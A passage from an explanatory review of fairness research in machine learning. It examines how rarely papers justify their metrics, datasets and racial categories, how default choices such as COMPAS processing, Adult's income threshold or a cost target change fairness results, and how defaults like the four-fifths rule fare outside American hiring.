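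Bhandari worked alone, chose papers by relevance until there were enough to analyse, and seems to have applied a generous standard. Bhandari's example of clear ethical reasoning is a sentence observing that medical chatbots keep defaulting to Western treatments, which suggests that biases remain in their training. The sentence doesn't identify who is harmed or how, an omission that Blodgett and colleagues had criticised in earlier papers. By their standard, fewer than nine of the 20 papers might pass.

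## Why do the measured rates of justification differ so much?

The rates differ mostly because researchers disagree about whether citing prior use counts as giving a reason. In Putman and colleagues' survey, 94% of papers gave a reason for their fairness metric if prior use counts, and 15% did if it doesn't. Among the 58 full papers at RecSys 2024, the shares that gave a reason for their datasets were 100% and 14%. Smaller differences come from which papers each team counted and how it coded them.

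### The counts on one scale

The table applies the four-step scale to the counts of reasons for metrics, datasets and racial categories. "Any reason" means step 2 or higher, and "argument or evidence" means step 3 or 4.

| Choice and study | Sample | Who coded | What counted as a reason | Any reason | Argument or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric, Putman and colleagues | 312 papers, 2015–2025 | Not stated | Citing earlier use, arguing for the metric or giving evidence | 293 (94%) | 47 (15%) |
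| Datasets, Beel and colleagues | 41 RecSys papers, 2023 | Not stated | A label such as "public", or the subject area or task | 41 (100%) | 0 to 13 (0–32%) |
| Datasets, Vente and colleagues | 58 RecSys papers, 2024 | Not stated | An explanation of why the data suit the experiment, with labels counted separately | 58 (100%) | 8 (14%) |
| Racial categories, Abdu and colleagues | 60 FAccT papers that mention race, 2018–2020 | First author alone | Any stated reason | 13 (22%) | Up to 5 (8%) |
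| Racial categories, same study | The 24 papers that name specific groups | First author alone | Any stated reason | 9 (38%) | Up to 5 (21%) |

The range for 2023 depends on whether naming a subject area, such as news, counts as a justification. For racial categories, the last column counts papers whose authors called the categories relevant to the context. Including the 11 replication studies would raise the count for metrics from 47 papers to 58, or 19%.

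The table omits Bean and colleagues' 53.4%, which is how often authors defend their own benchmarks, and Birhane and colleagues' 15%, which is how often machine-learning papers justify their social purpose.

The measured rates depend much more on what counts as a justification than on which choice is studied. Requiring an argument or evidence, rather than accepting any reason, lowers the rate by 79 percentage points for metrics and by 86 for datasets at RecSys 2024. Under the stricter standard, the rates for metrics, for datasets in 2024 and for named racial groups all lie between 14% and 21%. These samples are too small to show which of the three choices authors justify most often.

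Authors rarely omit a reason for choosing a metric or dataset, but 15 of the 24 papers that named racial groups gave no reason for choosing those groups. This may be because a metric needs a definition, and a definition usually comes with a citation, which a coder can count as prior use. Racial groups are often already a column in the data, so an author may not notice having chosen them. Abdu and colleagues observe that FAccT papers often spell out how they define fairness but seldom give details of the social categories those definitions rely on. Part of the gap may also come from the coding, since Putman and colleagues had a category for bare citations, while Abdu and colleagues collected direct quotations of authors' reasons.

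The same papers can yield very different rates, depending on what counts as a justification. In their abstract, Vente and colleagues write that 86% of RecSys 2024 papers "provide no justification" for their datasets, but in the body they write that 29 of those same papers "justify" their selection by calling the data "real-world". A year earlier, Beel and colleagues wrote that such labels justify a choice "indirectly" or explain it, then added that nobody had justified a choice in detail, so a reader could take a rate of either 100% or 0% from the same paragraph.

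Chien and colleagues describe the papers that Abdu and colleagues studied as "rarely explicitly describing or justifying their choices" of racial categories. The measured rate was 22% of all the papers, or 38% of those that named groups. If "rarely" can cover those rates, then Chien and colleagues' broader claim that papers rarely justify their metrics, datasets and framing is compatible with the strict column of the table, and is little evidence of whether authors cite prior use.

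### Papers that never made the choice

A measured rate of justification is too low if its denominator includes papers that had nothing to justify. Leaving out the 36 papers on race that named no groups raises the share with a reason from 22% to 38%. Four of those 36 gave a reason anyway, so excluding them made the increase smaller.

The same problem affects the survey of metrics less, where leaving out the 52 papers without a fairness analysis raises the strict rate from 15% to at most 18%. It may also affect the RecSys 2024 count, which was not limited to papers that tested algorithms offline and has no category for papers that needed no dataset. If eight of the 58 papers needed no dataset, the share that explained their datasets would be 16% instead of 14%.

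### Reasons that a coder does not see

Coders can count only the reasons authors wrote down. Abdu and colleagues acknowledge that authors may have cut their reasons to save space or moved them to a supplement. They say they counted only the main text because they were studying what authors make visible to readers.

A paper's reason for a choice may also be in a work it cites. Putman and colleagues' rules place a paper in the top category if it either provides or cites evidence that its metric is valid. Applying this rule properly means checking the cited works, and Putman and colleagues do not report whether their coders did so. If a fifth of the 235 papers that cited prior use pointed to a work with a good argument for the same kind of decision, 47 papers would join the 47 already at step 3 or 4, doubling the share to 30%. The weak support that Matos and colleagues found for many clinical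 metrics suggests that a fifth may be too high, at least in medicine.

Conference requirements also affect what authors write. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen et al., 2026) studied the limitations sections of papers from ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language technology. The section was optional until EMNLP made it mandatory in late 2022 and ACL did the same in 2023. Of the 15,944 papers accepted under the new rule up to 2025, only 95 (0.6%) lacked a separate section, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere. Low rates of justification may therefore be partly due to conferences not requiring it, though a requirement would not ensure that the reasons given were good.

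### Sampling error and coding error

Sampling error matters little for the RecSys count because Vente and colleagues surveyed every full paper from the 2024 conference. A conventional 95% interval around eight of 58 runs from 7% to 25%, but it would be relevant only if the 58 papers were a random sample from a larger body of research. They are not a random sample of recommender research, let alone of fairness research. Abdu and colleagues likewise claim nothing about papers outside their own sample.

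Coding error remains even when coders read every paper, and it affects rare categories most. Suppose that five of every 100 papers explain their choice, and that a coder misjudges one paper in ten, whether or not it explains its choice. On average, the coder correctly counts 4.5 of those five and wrongly counts 9.5 of the other 95. The measured rate is 14%, almost three times the true rate.

Errors can also push a count down. A coder who never credits a paper wrongly but misses one real explanation in three would report 14% when the true rate was 21%. Some coding rules make undercounting more likely. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a codebook for auditing AI safety papers that tells coders to "prefer the lower score" unless a paper explicitly shows that it meets a criterion. This rule is reasonable for doubtful cases, but the resulting rate is closer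 to a minimum than to a best guess. None of the counts in the table comes with a stated rule for doubtful cases.

An error rate of one in ten is realistic for coders. Two coders who each independently misjudge 10% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), and the specialists who coded language-model benchmarks for Bean and colleagues agreed on only about 76%. Thaeprasit and colleagues had two or three people label the limitations in 150 papers. The labelers' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.644, although they had used 30 of the papers to calibrate their understanding of the codes.

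Agreement is lower when annotators have to interpret what they read. In *CroissantMiner* (2026), annotators looked for 30 facts about datasets in each of 102 papers. Agreement was highest on facts that authors seldom report, such as how they filled in missing values (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect), because annotators easily agree when something is absent. On the dataset's publisher, agreement was slightly worse than chance (−0.09). Some annotators named the website that hosted the data, while others named the conference or the authors' institution.

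The same is probably true of reasons for a choice. Two coders will seldom disagree about a paper that gives no reason, but they may well disagree about whether "we use hospital data because we study hospitals" counts as an argument. The boundary between steps 2 and 3 is therefore probably the least reliable part of the scale, and the lower headline figures depend on it.

Agreement can also vary between fields. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), two annotators labelled 257 papers about evaluating AI, using a procedure that relied on a language model. Their labels matched exactly on 89.6% of the papers from the language-technology community but on only 69.2% of those from machine learning more broadly. The papers in Putman and colleagues' survey come from medicine, criminal justice, education and social work as well as computing, so one agreement figure for all 312 might hide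 similar differences.

Relying on one coder can be reasonable if agreement is tested first. For *MetaLead* (2026), a dataset of published experimental results, two annotators independently labelled the type of each experiment in five papers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. They revised their guidelines, scored 0.94 on five more papers, and then left the rest to a single annotator. Experiment type is probably easier to judge than quality of reasoning, but the same test would have shown how far to trust Abdu and colleagues' single coder on racial categories. Their first author did go through every paper a second time, which catches oversights but not a questionable reading of what counts as a reason.

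A high agreement figure can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders read all 312 papers on metrics, and each finds 15 with evidence of validity, but only ten of these are the same papers. They agree on 302 papers, or 97%. Two common measures that correct for chance give different verdicts:

- Cohen's kappa is 0.65. It treats most of the agreement as luck, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will usually match.
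- Gwet's AC1 is 0.96. It assumes that far less of the agreement is due to chance when nearly all the answers are the same.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure for this reason. In that study, scientists judged 908 items from reviews of research papers twice, and on some questions nearly all their answers fell on one side. For a count of justifications, however, neither number shows the most important fact in the example, which is that the two coders disagreed about half of the 20 papers that at least one of them credited with evidence. A team that reports a rate as low as 4.8% should also report how often its coders agreed on the papers that at least one of them credited.

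### What no study has measured

No study appears to have counted the reasons given for all three choices (metric, dataset and framing) in the same papers and also reported how often independent coders agreed. Chien and colleagues used the closest design and could have recorded the reasons by adding three fields to the list they filled in for each paper.

The research published in 2026 does not fill the gap. Putman and colleagues' January survey covers metrics and methods of analysis but not datasets. The recent reviews described in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) catalogue definitions, metrics and ways to reduce bias. *Fairness Definitions and Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drug Discovery* (2026) records the datasets, fairness definitions and goals set for the learning system in 24 studies and charts which choices occur together, but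 it does not appear to count the reasons for them. In recommender research, Owie and two colleagues presented at RecSys 2026 a tool for choosing datasets, but they still relied on the count from the 2024 conference.

Separate counts cannot show whether papers that justify one choice also justify the others. The strict rates are 15% for metrics, 14% for datasets and 21% for racial groups, but they come from different sets of papers. If all three rates applied to the same set, and justifying one choice made a paper no more or less likely to justify the others, only about 0.4% of papers, or one in 230, would justify all three. If the justifications overlapped as much as possible, the share could be as high as 14%.

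## Do default choices change what a study finds?

In most experiments, changing one choice and holding the rest of a study fixed changes the fairness result, sometimes enough to make the fairest system look like the least fair. The change tends to be small when the new choice is similar to the old one, such as a related metric or data from the same survey a few years later. These experiments show how much a result depends on a default, but not whether the default was the wrong choice.

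### Changing the metric

To test how much the choice of metric matters, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a simple classifier 25 times on each of seven datasets, with a different training and test split each time. They scored it with 26 metrics from an IBM fairness toolkit. Under the toolkit's limits, a difference between groups passes if it is within 0.1 of zero, and a ratio passes if it is between 0.8 and 1.2.

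On every dataset, the classifier was fair by some metrics and unfair by others. It was unfair by 23% of the metrics on student grades, 54% on COMPAS, 58% on Adult and 77% on a list of Titanic passengers. Seven of the 26 metrics add little information, because the classifier was fair by six of them in 40 of 42 cases and unfair by the seventh every time. Without those seven, the shares still range from 26% to 89%.

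The team then grouped metrics whose scores rose and fell together, which produced seven clusters. The largest contains the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, and the classifier trained on COMPAS was unfair by all eight of its metrics. The two metrics in a smaller cluster compare how often positive predictions are wrong in each group, and the same classifier was fair by both. ProPublica and Northpointe had disagreed along the same lines about the original COMPAS scores.

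A study's finding can also depend on whether it compares two groups by the difference between their selection rates or by the ratio. On student grades, the difference passed the fairness test but the ratio failed. If a classifier selects 10% of one group and 15% of another, the difference is only 0.05, but the ratio is 0.67.

The choice of metric also affects whether a method for removing bias appears to work. One popular method, reweighing, gives training examples more or less weight depending on the person's group and outcome. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues applied it to COMPAS and measured these median gaps between the two groups:

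| Gap between groups | Before reweighing | After reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 27.3 points | 0.4 points |
| False positive rate | 18.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Share of positive predictions that are wrong | 4.0 points | 13.8 points |
| Share of negative predictions that are wrong | 6.7 points | 11.3 points |

A paper that used equalized odds would report that reweighing had removed nearly all the bias, while one that used predictive parity would report that it had made a fair classifier unfair, since the gap rose past the toolkit's limit of 10 points. Both papers would be correct, and Chouldechova's proof predicts this conflict when base rates differ.

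### Combining several groups into one score

A fairness metric gives one gap between two groups but six among four groups, one for each pair, so a researcher who wants a single score has to combine them. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) calls the rule for combining the gaps a meta-metric. Most earlier work on several groups reports the largest gap, usually without discussing alternatives.

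Suppose two models each pick patients from four groups for a hospital's care programme. Model M finds 80% of the patients who need care in three groups and 50% in the fourth. Model N finds 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%.

| Rule for combining the six gaps | Model M | Model N | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 30 | 30 | Tie |
| Sum of the gaps | 90 | 100 | M |
| Sum of the squared gaps | 2,700 | 2,000 | N |
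| Pairs more than 5 points apart | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | M |
| Pairs more than 25 points apart | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | N |

Every row uses the same metric, equal opportunity, on the same predictions. The rules differ in whether a serious disadvantage for one group counts as worse than moderate disadvantages for several.

On real data, too, the fairest model can depend on the rule used to summarize gaps between groups. Monnier and colleagues trained seven common types of model on Adult and measured equal opportunity across ten groups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest under at least one rule. One came first under the largest-gap rule and last under every rule that counted the pairs above a threshold. Some of the groups contain very few people with high incomes, so chance may explain part of the changes in ranking, but a researcher choosing among the models would still face these contradictory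 rankings.

### Changing the test for a language model

The tests that researchers use on language models differ more from one another than the metrics for classifiers do. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ran three kinds of test on the same five models, with the same list of 31 nationalities in each, so that only the method differed:

- The first used BBQ, the question set about social groups, and scored each model by its share of correct answers.
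- The second put about 350 loaded questions on each topic to the models, such as why women are so dramatic, and had another language model rate each reply for bias.
- The third put different nationalities or names into otherwise identical prompts and measured how much the tone of the replies changed.

On nationality, the smaller of two Llama models ranked last on the BBQ benchmark, second with a language model as judge, and third on tone. On gender, Flan-T5 ranked first with the language-model judge and last on tone.

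The replies help explain the reversals. One BBQ question describes a British friend who was rude to the guests at an event, then asks who is a rude guest. Llama replied that the question was not answerable, which counted against it, although a cautious reply is little evidence of prejudice. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan-T5 replied only that they are competitive, and the judge gave it 7 out of 10. Llama's longer reply about history and culture got 5, which the researchers counted as biased.

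The experiment covers only five models, all now old, and one of them also served as the judge. Berrayana and colleagues set some cut-offs by looking at sample outputs, and they report no figure for how closely the rankings agree. But rankings of leading models also differed in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, so the problem is not limited to weak models.

### Changing the dataset

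The public version of Adult shows only whether a person earned more than $50,000, so researchers could not try another threshold until *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the file to a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. The paper matched 13 of Adult's 15 columns exactly and rebuilt a slightly larger version with the actual incomes of 49,531 people.

In 1994, 76% of Americans with an income earned less than $50,000, but the share was 88% among Black people and 89% among women. A classifier that predicted that everyone earned less than $50,000 would therefore be right for roughly those shares of each group. A standard classifier trained on Adult is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. Classifiers are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups, but a paper that compared accuracy on Adult would find the opposite, mainly because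 few Black people and women in the dataset earned more than $50,000.

Ding and colleagues then varied the income threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000 and tested three standard methods for achieving demographic parity. The methods reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000, which was close to the median income, than near $50,000. With one method, the gap in true positive rates also grew steadily as the threshold rose. Hundreds of fairness papers have used Adult at its default $50,000 threshold, where these methods appear to reduce accuracy less than they would near the median.

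The team also built new datasets from a much larger census survey, which let them run the same experiment in every US state. A method that rewrites the training data to hide people's group membership reduced the gap in selection rates by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Another method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A classifier that satisfied demographic parity in the state where the team trained it could violate it in another state.

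The geographic level at which a researcher applies a method also affects the result. When the team applied the data-rewriting method to the whole country at once, the gap between white and Black people's selection rates fell from 17.7 to 16.6 points. When they applied it state by state and pooled the results, the gap fell from 16.9 to 14.0 points. A researcher could therefore find that the method removes about one point or about three, for the same people and the same task.

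### Changing how a team prepares the dataset

Two papers that use the same dataset may test different people, because researchers process the data before they use it. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 uses of 36 datasets in 142 papers. In 98 of the 262 uses that involved a prediction task, the papers and their code were too vague to show which facts about people the classifier used. In another 34, a knowledgeable reader would have had to guess. Only 39% of the 280 uses came with source code.

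Simson, Fabris and Kern's first case study concerns COMPAS, whose records sort defendants into six racial groups. Of 69 papers that used it, 59 gave enough information to show what they did with these groups. Only one kept all six, while 38 discarded some defendants and 20 merged groups. In 53 of the 59 papers, just two groups remained. The papers processed race in eight different ways, and only the paper that kept all six groups left Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. They show how these choices change who is in the data, but they did not compute how much the fairness scores differ between the eight versions.

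They measured the effect on fairness scores for Bank, a dataset of a Portuguese bank's sales calls used to predict whether a customer will open a savings deposit. Nine papers in their sample used it, in seven ways. Between them, the papers used two versions of the file, treated age, job or marital status as the sensitive attribute, and split age into two groups in three ways.

The team trained 13 models on each of the seven versions, averaged the results over ten splits of the data, and ranked the models by accuracy (measured by F1 score) and by fairness (measured by equalized odds). They then compared the rankings between versions using a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.747 for the accuracy rankings and 0.04 for the fairness rankings. In one case, the second-fairest model on one version was the second least fair on another.

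The near-zero correlation is less surprising given that some of the seven versions compare people of different ages and others compare people with different jobs, and a model can treat one pair of groups equally and the other unequally. Within each version, the fairest and least fair models also differed by only 0.10 on average, so small changes could reorder them. Still, a reader who knows only that a paper tested its models on Bank cannot tell which of these seven comparisons it made.

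### Changing what the system predicts

The best-known experiment on problem framing concerns a US health-care algorithm that predicted costs as a stand-in for illness. Large health systems use it to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the algorithm's scores, medical records and actual costs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

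The algorithm was close to fair when judged on cost, which it was built to predict. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were.

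Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, compared with 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

Predicting illness instead of cost reduced performance only slightly. The patients in the cost model's top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those in the illness model's top 3%, and the models did about equally well on the other outcomes. The different models' scores were also highly correlated, so a researcher who compared them across all patients would have seen little reason to worry about the target. But the programme enrols only the highest-ranked patients, and in that group predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

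A larger and more often quoted figure from the same paper, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the enrolment line with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the line. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available when a model makes its predictions, so 14.1% against 26.7% is the fairer estimate of what a different target would achieve. The count of conditions is also imperfect, because it includes only diagnosed conditions, and people with less access to care may have fewer diagnoses.

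### Changing everything at once

Experiments that change one choice at a time can miss effects that appear only when two choices change together. Psychologists faced a similar problem when different teams drew different conclusions from the same data, and some of them responded with multiverse analysis, which runs a study under every reasonable combination of decisions. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted it to fairness. Their version has six steps:

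1. List the decisions that someone building or testing the system has to make, with the plausible options for each, including decisions that people usually make without noticing.
2. Combine the options in every possible way. Each combination is a "universe".
3. Train and score a model in every universe.
4. Look at how widely the fairness scores vary.
5. Calculate how much of the variation each decision, or combination of decisions, explains.
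6. Examine the most influential decisions in detail.

They tried it on one of the new census datasets from Ding and colleagues, where the task is to predict whether someone on a low income has public health insurance. They listed nine design decisions, such as whether the model may use race, how to group ages and what type of model to train. Each has two to five options, which gives

4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 61,440 universes.

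For each one they computed the equalized odds difference, the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates between racial groups. It ranges from 0, perfectly fair, to 1, completely unfair.

Fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and had little to do with accuracy, which was similar for most models. The most influential decision was how to divide the records between training and testing, which few researchers would connect with fairness. On its own it explained 37.5% of the variation in fairness scores, and its interaction with the choice of cut-off explained another 31.3%. A cut-off that singled out the lowest-scoring 10% of people produced the least fair models under one way of dividing the records, but the fairest on average under the other three. An experiment that varied only the cut-off would therefore have reached different conclusions depending on how it divided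 the data.

The second part of the study varied only how the team tested the models. The team could compare white people with everyone else or compare every racial group separately, keep or drop the smallest groups, and test on all the people or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens. That makes 28 ways to test each model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model, which the team picked because its scores varied by a typical amount, scored 0.64 when they compared every racial group separately and 0.02 when they compared white people with everyone else.

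Small groups probably cause much of this spread. The rarest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data. If a test includes only two insured people from a group, the group's true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a very large gap can appear by chance. Merging the small groups removes this noise but also hides any real unfairness towards them. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern make no general claims about which decisions matter most, because they studied one task and another team might have listed different options as plausible.

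The method can be run with relatively little computation. Analyzing a random 1% of the universes, about 600 models, identified the same influential decisions as analyzing the full set. Testing one finished model in 28 ways requires no extra training.

### Reporting only the best score

When results vary this much, a team can choose among them after seeing the scores. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern call this "fairness hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which scientists vary an analysis until it produces a statistically significant result. A company that wanted its insurance model to look fair could report only the 0.02 and describe that test accurately, and readers would not see the problem unless they knew about the other 27 tests.

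Trying several metrics works in the same way. Suppose an unfair classifier has a 20% chance of passing any one fairness test. If a team runs seven independent tests and reports only the most flattering, the chance that it has a pass to report is

1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 79%.

Real metrics overlap, so the true chance would be lower. But the seven clusters that Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues found suggest there are several fairly separate tests to try.

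Most papers in the survey by Putman and colleagues justified their metric by prior use, but this does little to stop a team from choosing the metric that gave the best score, since it can find a precedent for any common one. The same applies to processing COMPAS, where a team can cite 38 papers that discarded defendants and 20 that merged groups. An argument based on how a model will be used is harder to fit to any result. A hospital that measures equal opportunity because missed patients lose treatment cannot easily use the same argument to report predictive parity instead.

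None of these experiments measures how often researchers cherry-pick their results, and a team can get a favorable score without meaning to. Someone who follows a tutorial that merges all the minority groups will get the 0.02 and never see the 0.64, and their published paper will look the same as if they had chosen the 0.02 deliberately.

### When the result survives

Some results do hold up when a choice changes, and a researcher could fairly object that the experiments above were set up to find results that don't. The metrics in the study by Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues disagreed far less within clusters than between them. In six of the seven clusters, the metrics agreed completely on at least half of the datasets. The difference in selection rates, which measures demographic parity, and the average of the two gaps behind equalized odds led to the same verdict on all seven datasets.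 On data like these, replacing one with the other would usually not change which classifiers a paper called unfair.

Rankings can also be stable when there are few groups. Monnier and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of results for four groups and ranked them under different rules for combining the gaps between groups. Correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, where 1 means the same order. With eight groups, they fell to between 0.49 and 0.79. Most fairness papers compare only two groups, where the choice of rule hardly affects the ranking, but they often get to two by merging or discarding other groups.

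The year the data came from made less difference than the place. Ding and colleagues trained a classifier on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, but the gap in selection rates stayed almost constant, and classifiers that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 still did so in 2018. Four years is a short period, and the new files came from the same survey with the same questions, so this is weak evidence about the effects of reusing data from 1994.

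The broadest evidence comes from Simson and colleagues, who tested seven bias-reduction methods and an ordinary classifier on their collection of 44 datasets. They combined the datasets with different sensitive attributes to make 136 test cases and repeated each five times, which produced 5,440 models. Three of the methods tended to rank well, so a researcher who had tested on a few familiar datasets might have picked a reasonable one. But no method won consistently, and rankings varied considerably from case to case. Many of the methods also changed the scores by no more than 0.01, so the differences being ranked were often small. One of the three better methods sometimes failed to produce a usable classifier, which a test on one or two popular datasets could easily miss.

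## What goes wrong when a default is carried to another country?

A metric, dataset or framing that suits one country may be unlawful in another, leave out the groups that matter there, or measure something different. Legal texts and interviews give many examples of defaults that do not fit, but there is much less evidence measuring harm to people.

### The portability trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) named the general problem the portability trap in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Designers fall into it when they take a solution built for one social setting and reuse it in another without understanding how it may mislead or do harm there.

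The trap comes from the habit of writing code that works anywhere, which computer scientists usually admire. Machine learning encourages this habit by grouping problems by the kind of prediction they require. Whether a defendant will reoffend and whether a borrower will default are both yes-or-no questions, so a better classifier seems to suit both courts and banks. Many fairness papers extend the habit by choosing one definition of fairness and treating it as suitable for any classifier.

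Selbst and colleagues argue that designing a system to be fair in one setting makes it harder to reuse in another. A team that builds a risk score for one court should consider how its judges respond to scores, what else they can do with a defendant, and how far to trust the arrest records. Doing this well makes the system less suited to any other court. The same problem can arise within one country, since fairness concerns may differ enough between two court districts.

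One example comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for an aid project in West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers had assumed different standards for electrical sockets and had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity.

Selbst and colleagues offer an argument with examples, and they did not test a system in two places. "Portability" also covers several kinds of failure, which call for different evidence:

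- A choice may be unlawful elsewhere, or lack the legal standing it had at home. Statutes and court decisions can show this.
- A choice may be irrelevant elsewhere, because it compares groups that matter little there and leaves out groups that matter a lot. People who know the society can show this.
- A choice may measure something else there, because the records or words that go into the formula mean something different. Showing this requires a check of the data or of the test itself.

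### Which attributes the law protects

In their survey of 142 fairness papers, Simson, Fabris and Kern also compared the attributes in fairness datasets with those protected by eight legal sources. Six are human rights instruments: the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the African, Arab, ASEAN, American and EU charters or declarations. The other two are US lending law and EU hiring law.

| Attribute | Human rights instruments that name it (of 6) | US lending law | EU hiring law |
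|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Sex or gender | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Language | 6 | No | No |
| Social origin | 5 | No | No |
| Property or wealth | 5 | No | No |
| Disability | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Age | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Marital status | 0 | Yes | No |

Every legal source protects race and sex, the usual sensitive attributes in fairness research. Only two of the six human rights instruments include age. Nearly all six include language, social origin and wealth, but neither of the two specialised bodies of law does, although US lending law protects people who receive public assistance.

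None of the 36 datasets that Simson, Fabris and Kern examined recorded religion, belief or opinion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but none of the 233 experiments whose choice of attribute was clear enough to reconstruct used them as sensitive attributes. Socioeconomic status was more often available, but researchers seldom used it. Researchers can use the Adult dataset to test whether predictions differ between men and women, but not whether a system treats poor people worse, because income is the prediction target.

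Privacy law can make a default that is lawful in one country restricted in another. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans the use of particularly sensitive data, such as religion, health, and racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. An American team can compute error rates by race from public court records, but a European team may first need a legal basis for holding data on race. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) notes that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act included an exception allowing the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.

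Simson, Fabris and Kern don't think privacy law is the whole explanation, since researchers also neglect wealth data they already have. Race data can't replace data on religion. US government classifications have counted people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white, so a comparison of Black and white borrowers could miss discrimination against many Muslims.

The comparison shows which attributes a test would have to cover to match the law, but not how common discrimination is on each ground. It also leaves out most national laws, as Simson, Fabris and Kern acknowledge. No row lists caste, though "social origin" or "birth" might cover it.

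### The four-fifths rule outside American hiring

Fairness researchers have carried the four-fifths rule, also called the 80% rule, further than any other legal default. It comes from the American law of disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally. Federal hiring guidelines apply the rule to the rates at which an employer selects people of each race, sex or ethnic group. If one group's rate is below 80% of the highest, enforcement agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact.

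The 80% rule is only a starting point even in American employment cases. A court first looks for a statistical disparity linked to the employer's practice. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The workers can still win if they show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. Selbst and colleagues write that it is incorrect to think of disparate impact as the 80% threshold alone.

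Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace how the rule became a general fairness metric, beginning with a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues. They identify several changes:

- Evidence of disparate impact became the definition of it.
- Hiring became any decision with a good and a bad outcome.
- Race, sex and ethnic groups became any attribute that splits people in two.
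- The group with the highest selection rate became the majority group.

The 0.8 threshold can mislead when it moves from hiring to medicine, as the care programme shows. The hospital picks 50% of group A and 32% of group B, so the selection ratio is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64. A tutorial for AI Fairness 360, IBM's toolkit, applies the threshold to data on medical spending, and by its standard the hospital's system would be unfair. But a system that picked exactly the patients who need care would take 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. Its ratio would be 0.40, so it would look even less fair than the hospital's flawed system.

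An employer with a ratio of 0.40 could try to show that its test measures what the job requires. The hospital could likewise point to the difference in need, but the metric leaves out that step. The low ratio might still be a useful warning. If group B had 30 more sick patients whom the records missed, need would be equal in the two groups, and 0.64 would reflect a real shortfall in care. Deciding which explanation is right takes evidence about illness, and there is no medical reason to set the threshold at 0.8.

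The ratio also ignores the number of people involved. Picking five of ten people from one group and three of ten from another gives 0.6, which fails, although chance could easily produce that difference. Picking 50% of 10,000 people and 42% of another 10,000 gives 0.84, which passes, although the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. Watkins and colleagues report that American courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule.

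Software has spread the threshold anyway. Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested 80%. Aequitas also applied it to other measures, such as the ratio of false positive rates. Only Fairlearn suggested no threshold, and one data scientist who looked for one there took the 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

European law does not supply a replacement. Barr and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness, while New York City has detailed rules for bias audits of hiring tools. A developer in Europe who wants a number will therefore find one more easily in American software than in the Act.

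The rule may soon lose some of its official standing in the United States. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to rescind parts of the guidelines that contain it. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Researchers who justify the 80% threshold by American employment law will have to check whether the agency still uses it.

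### Which groups and harms matter in India

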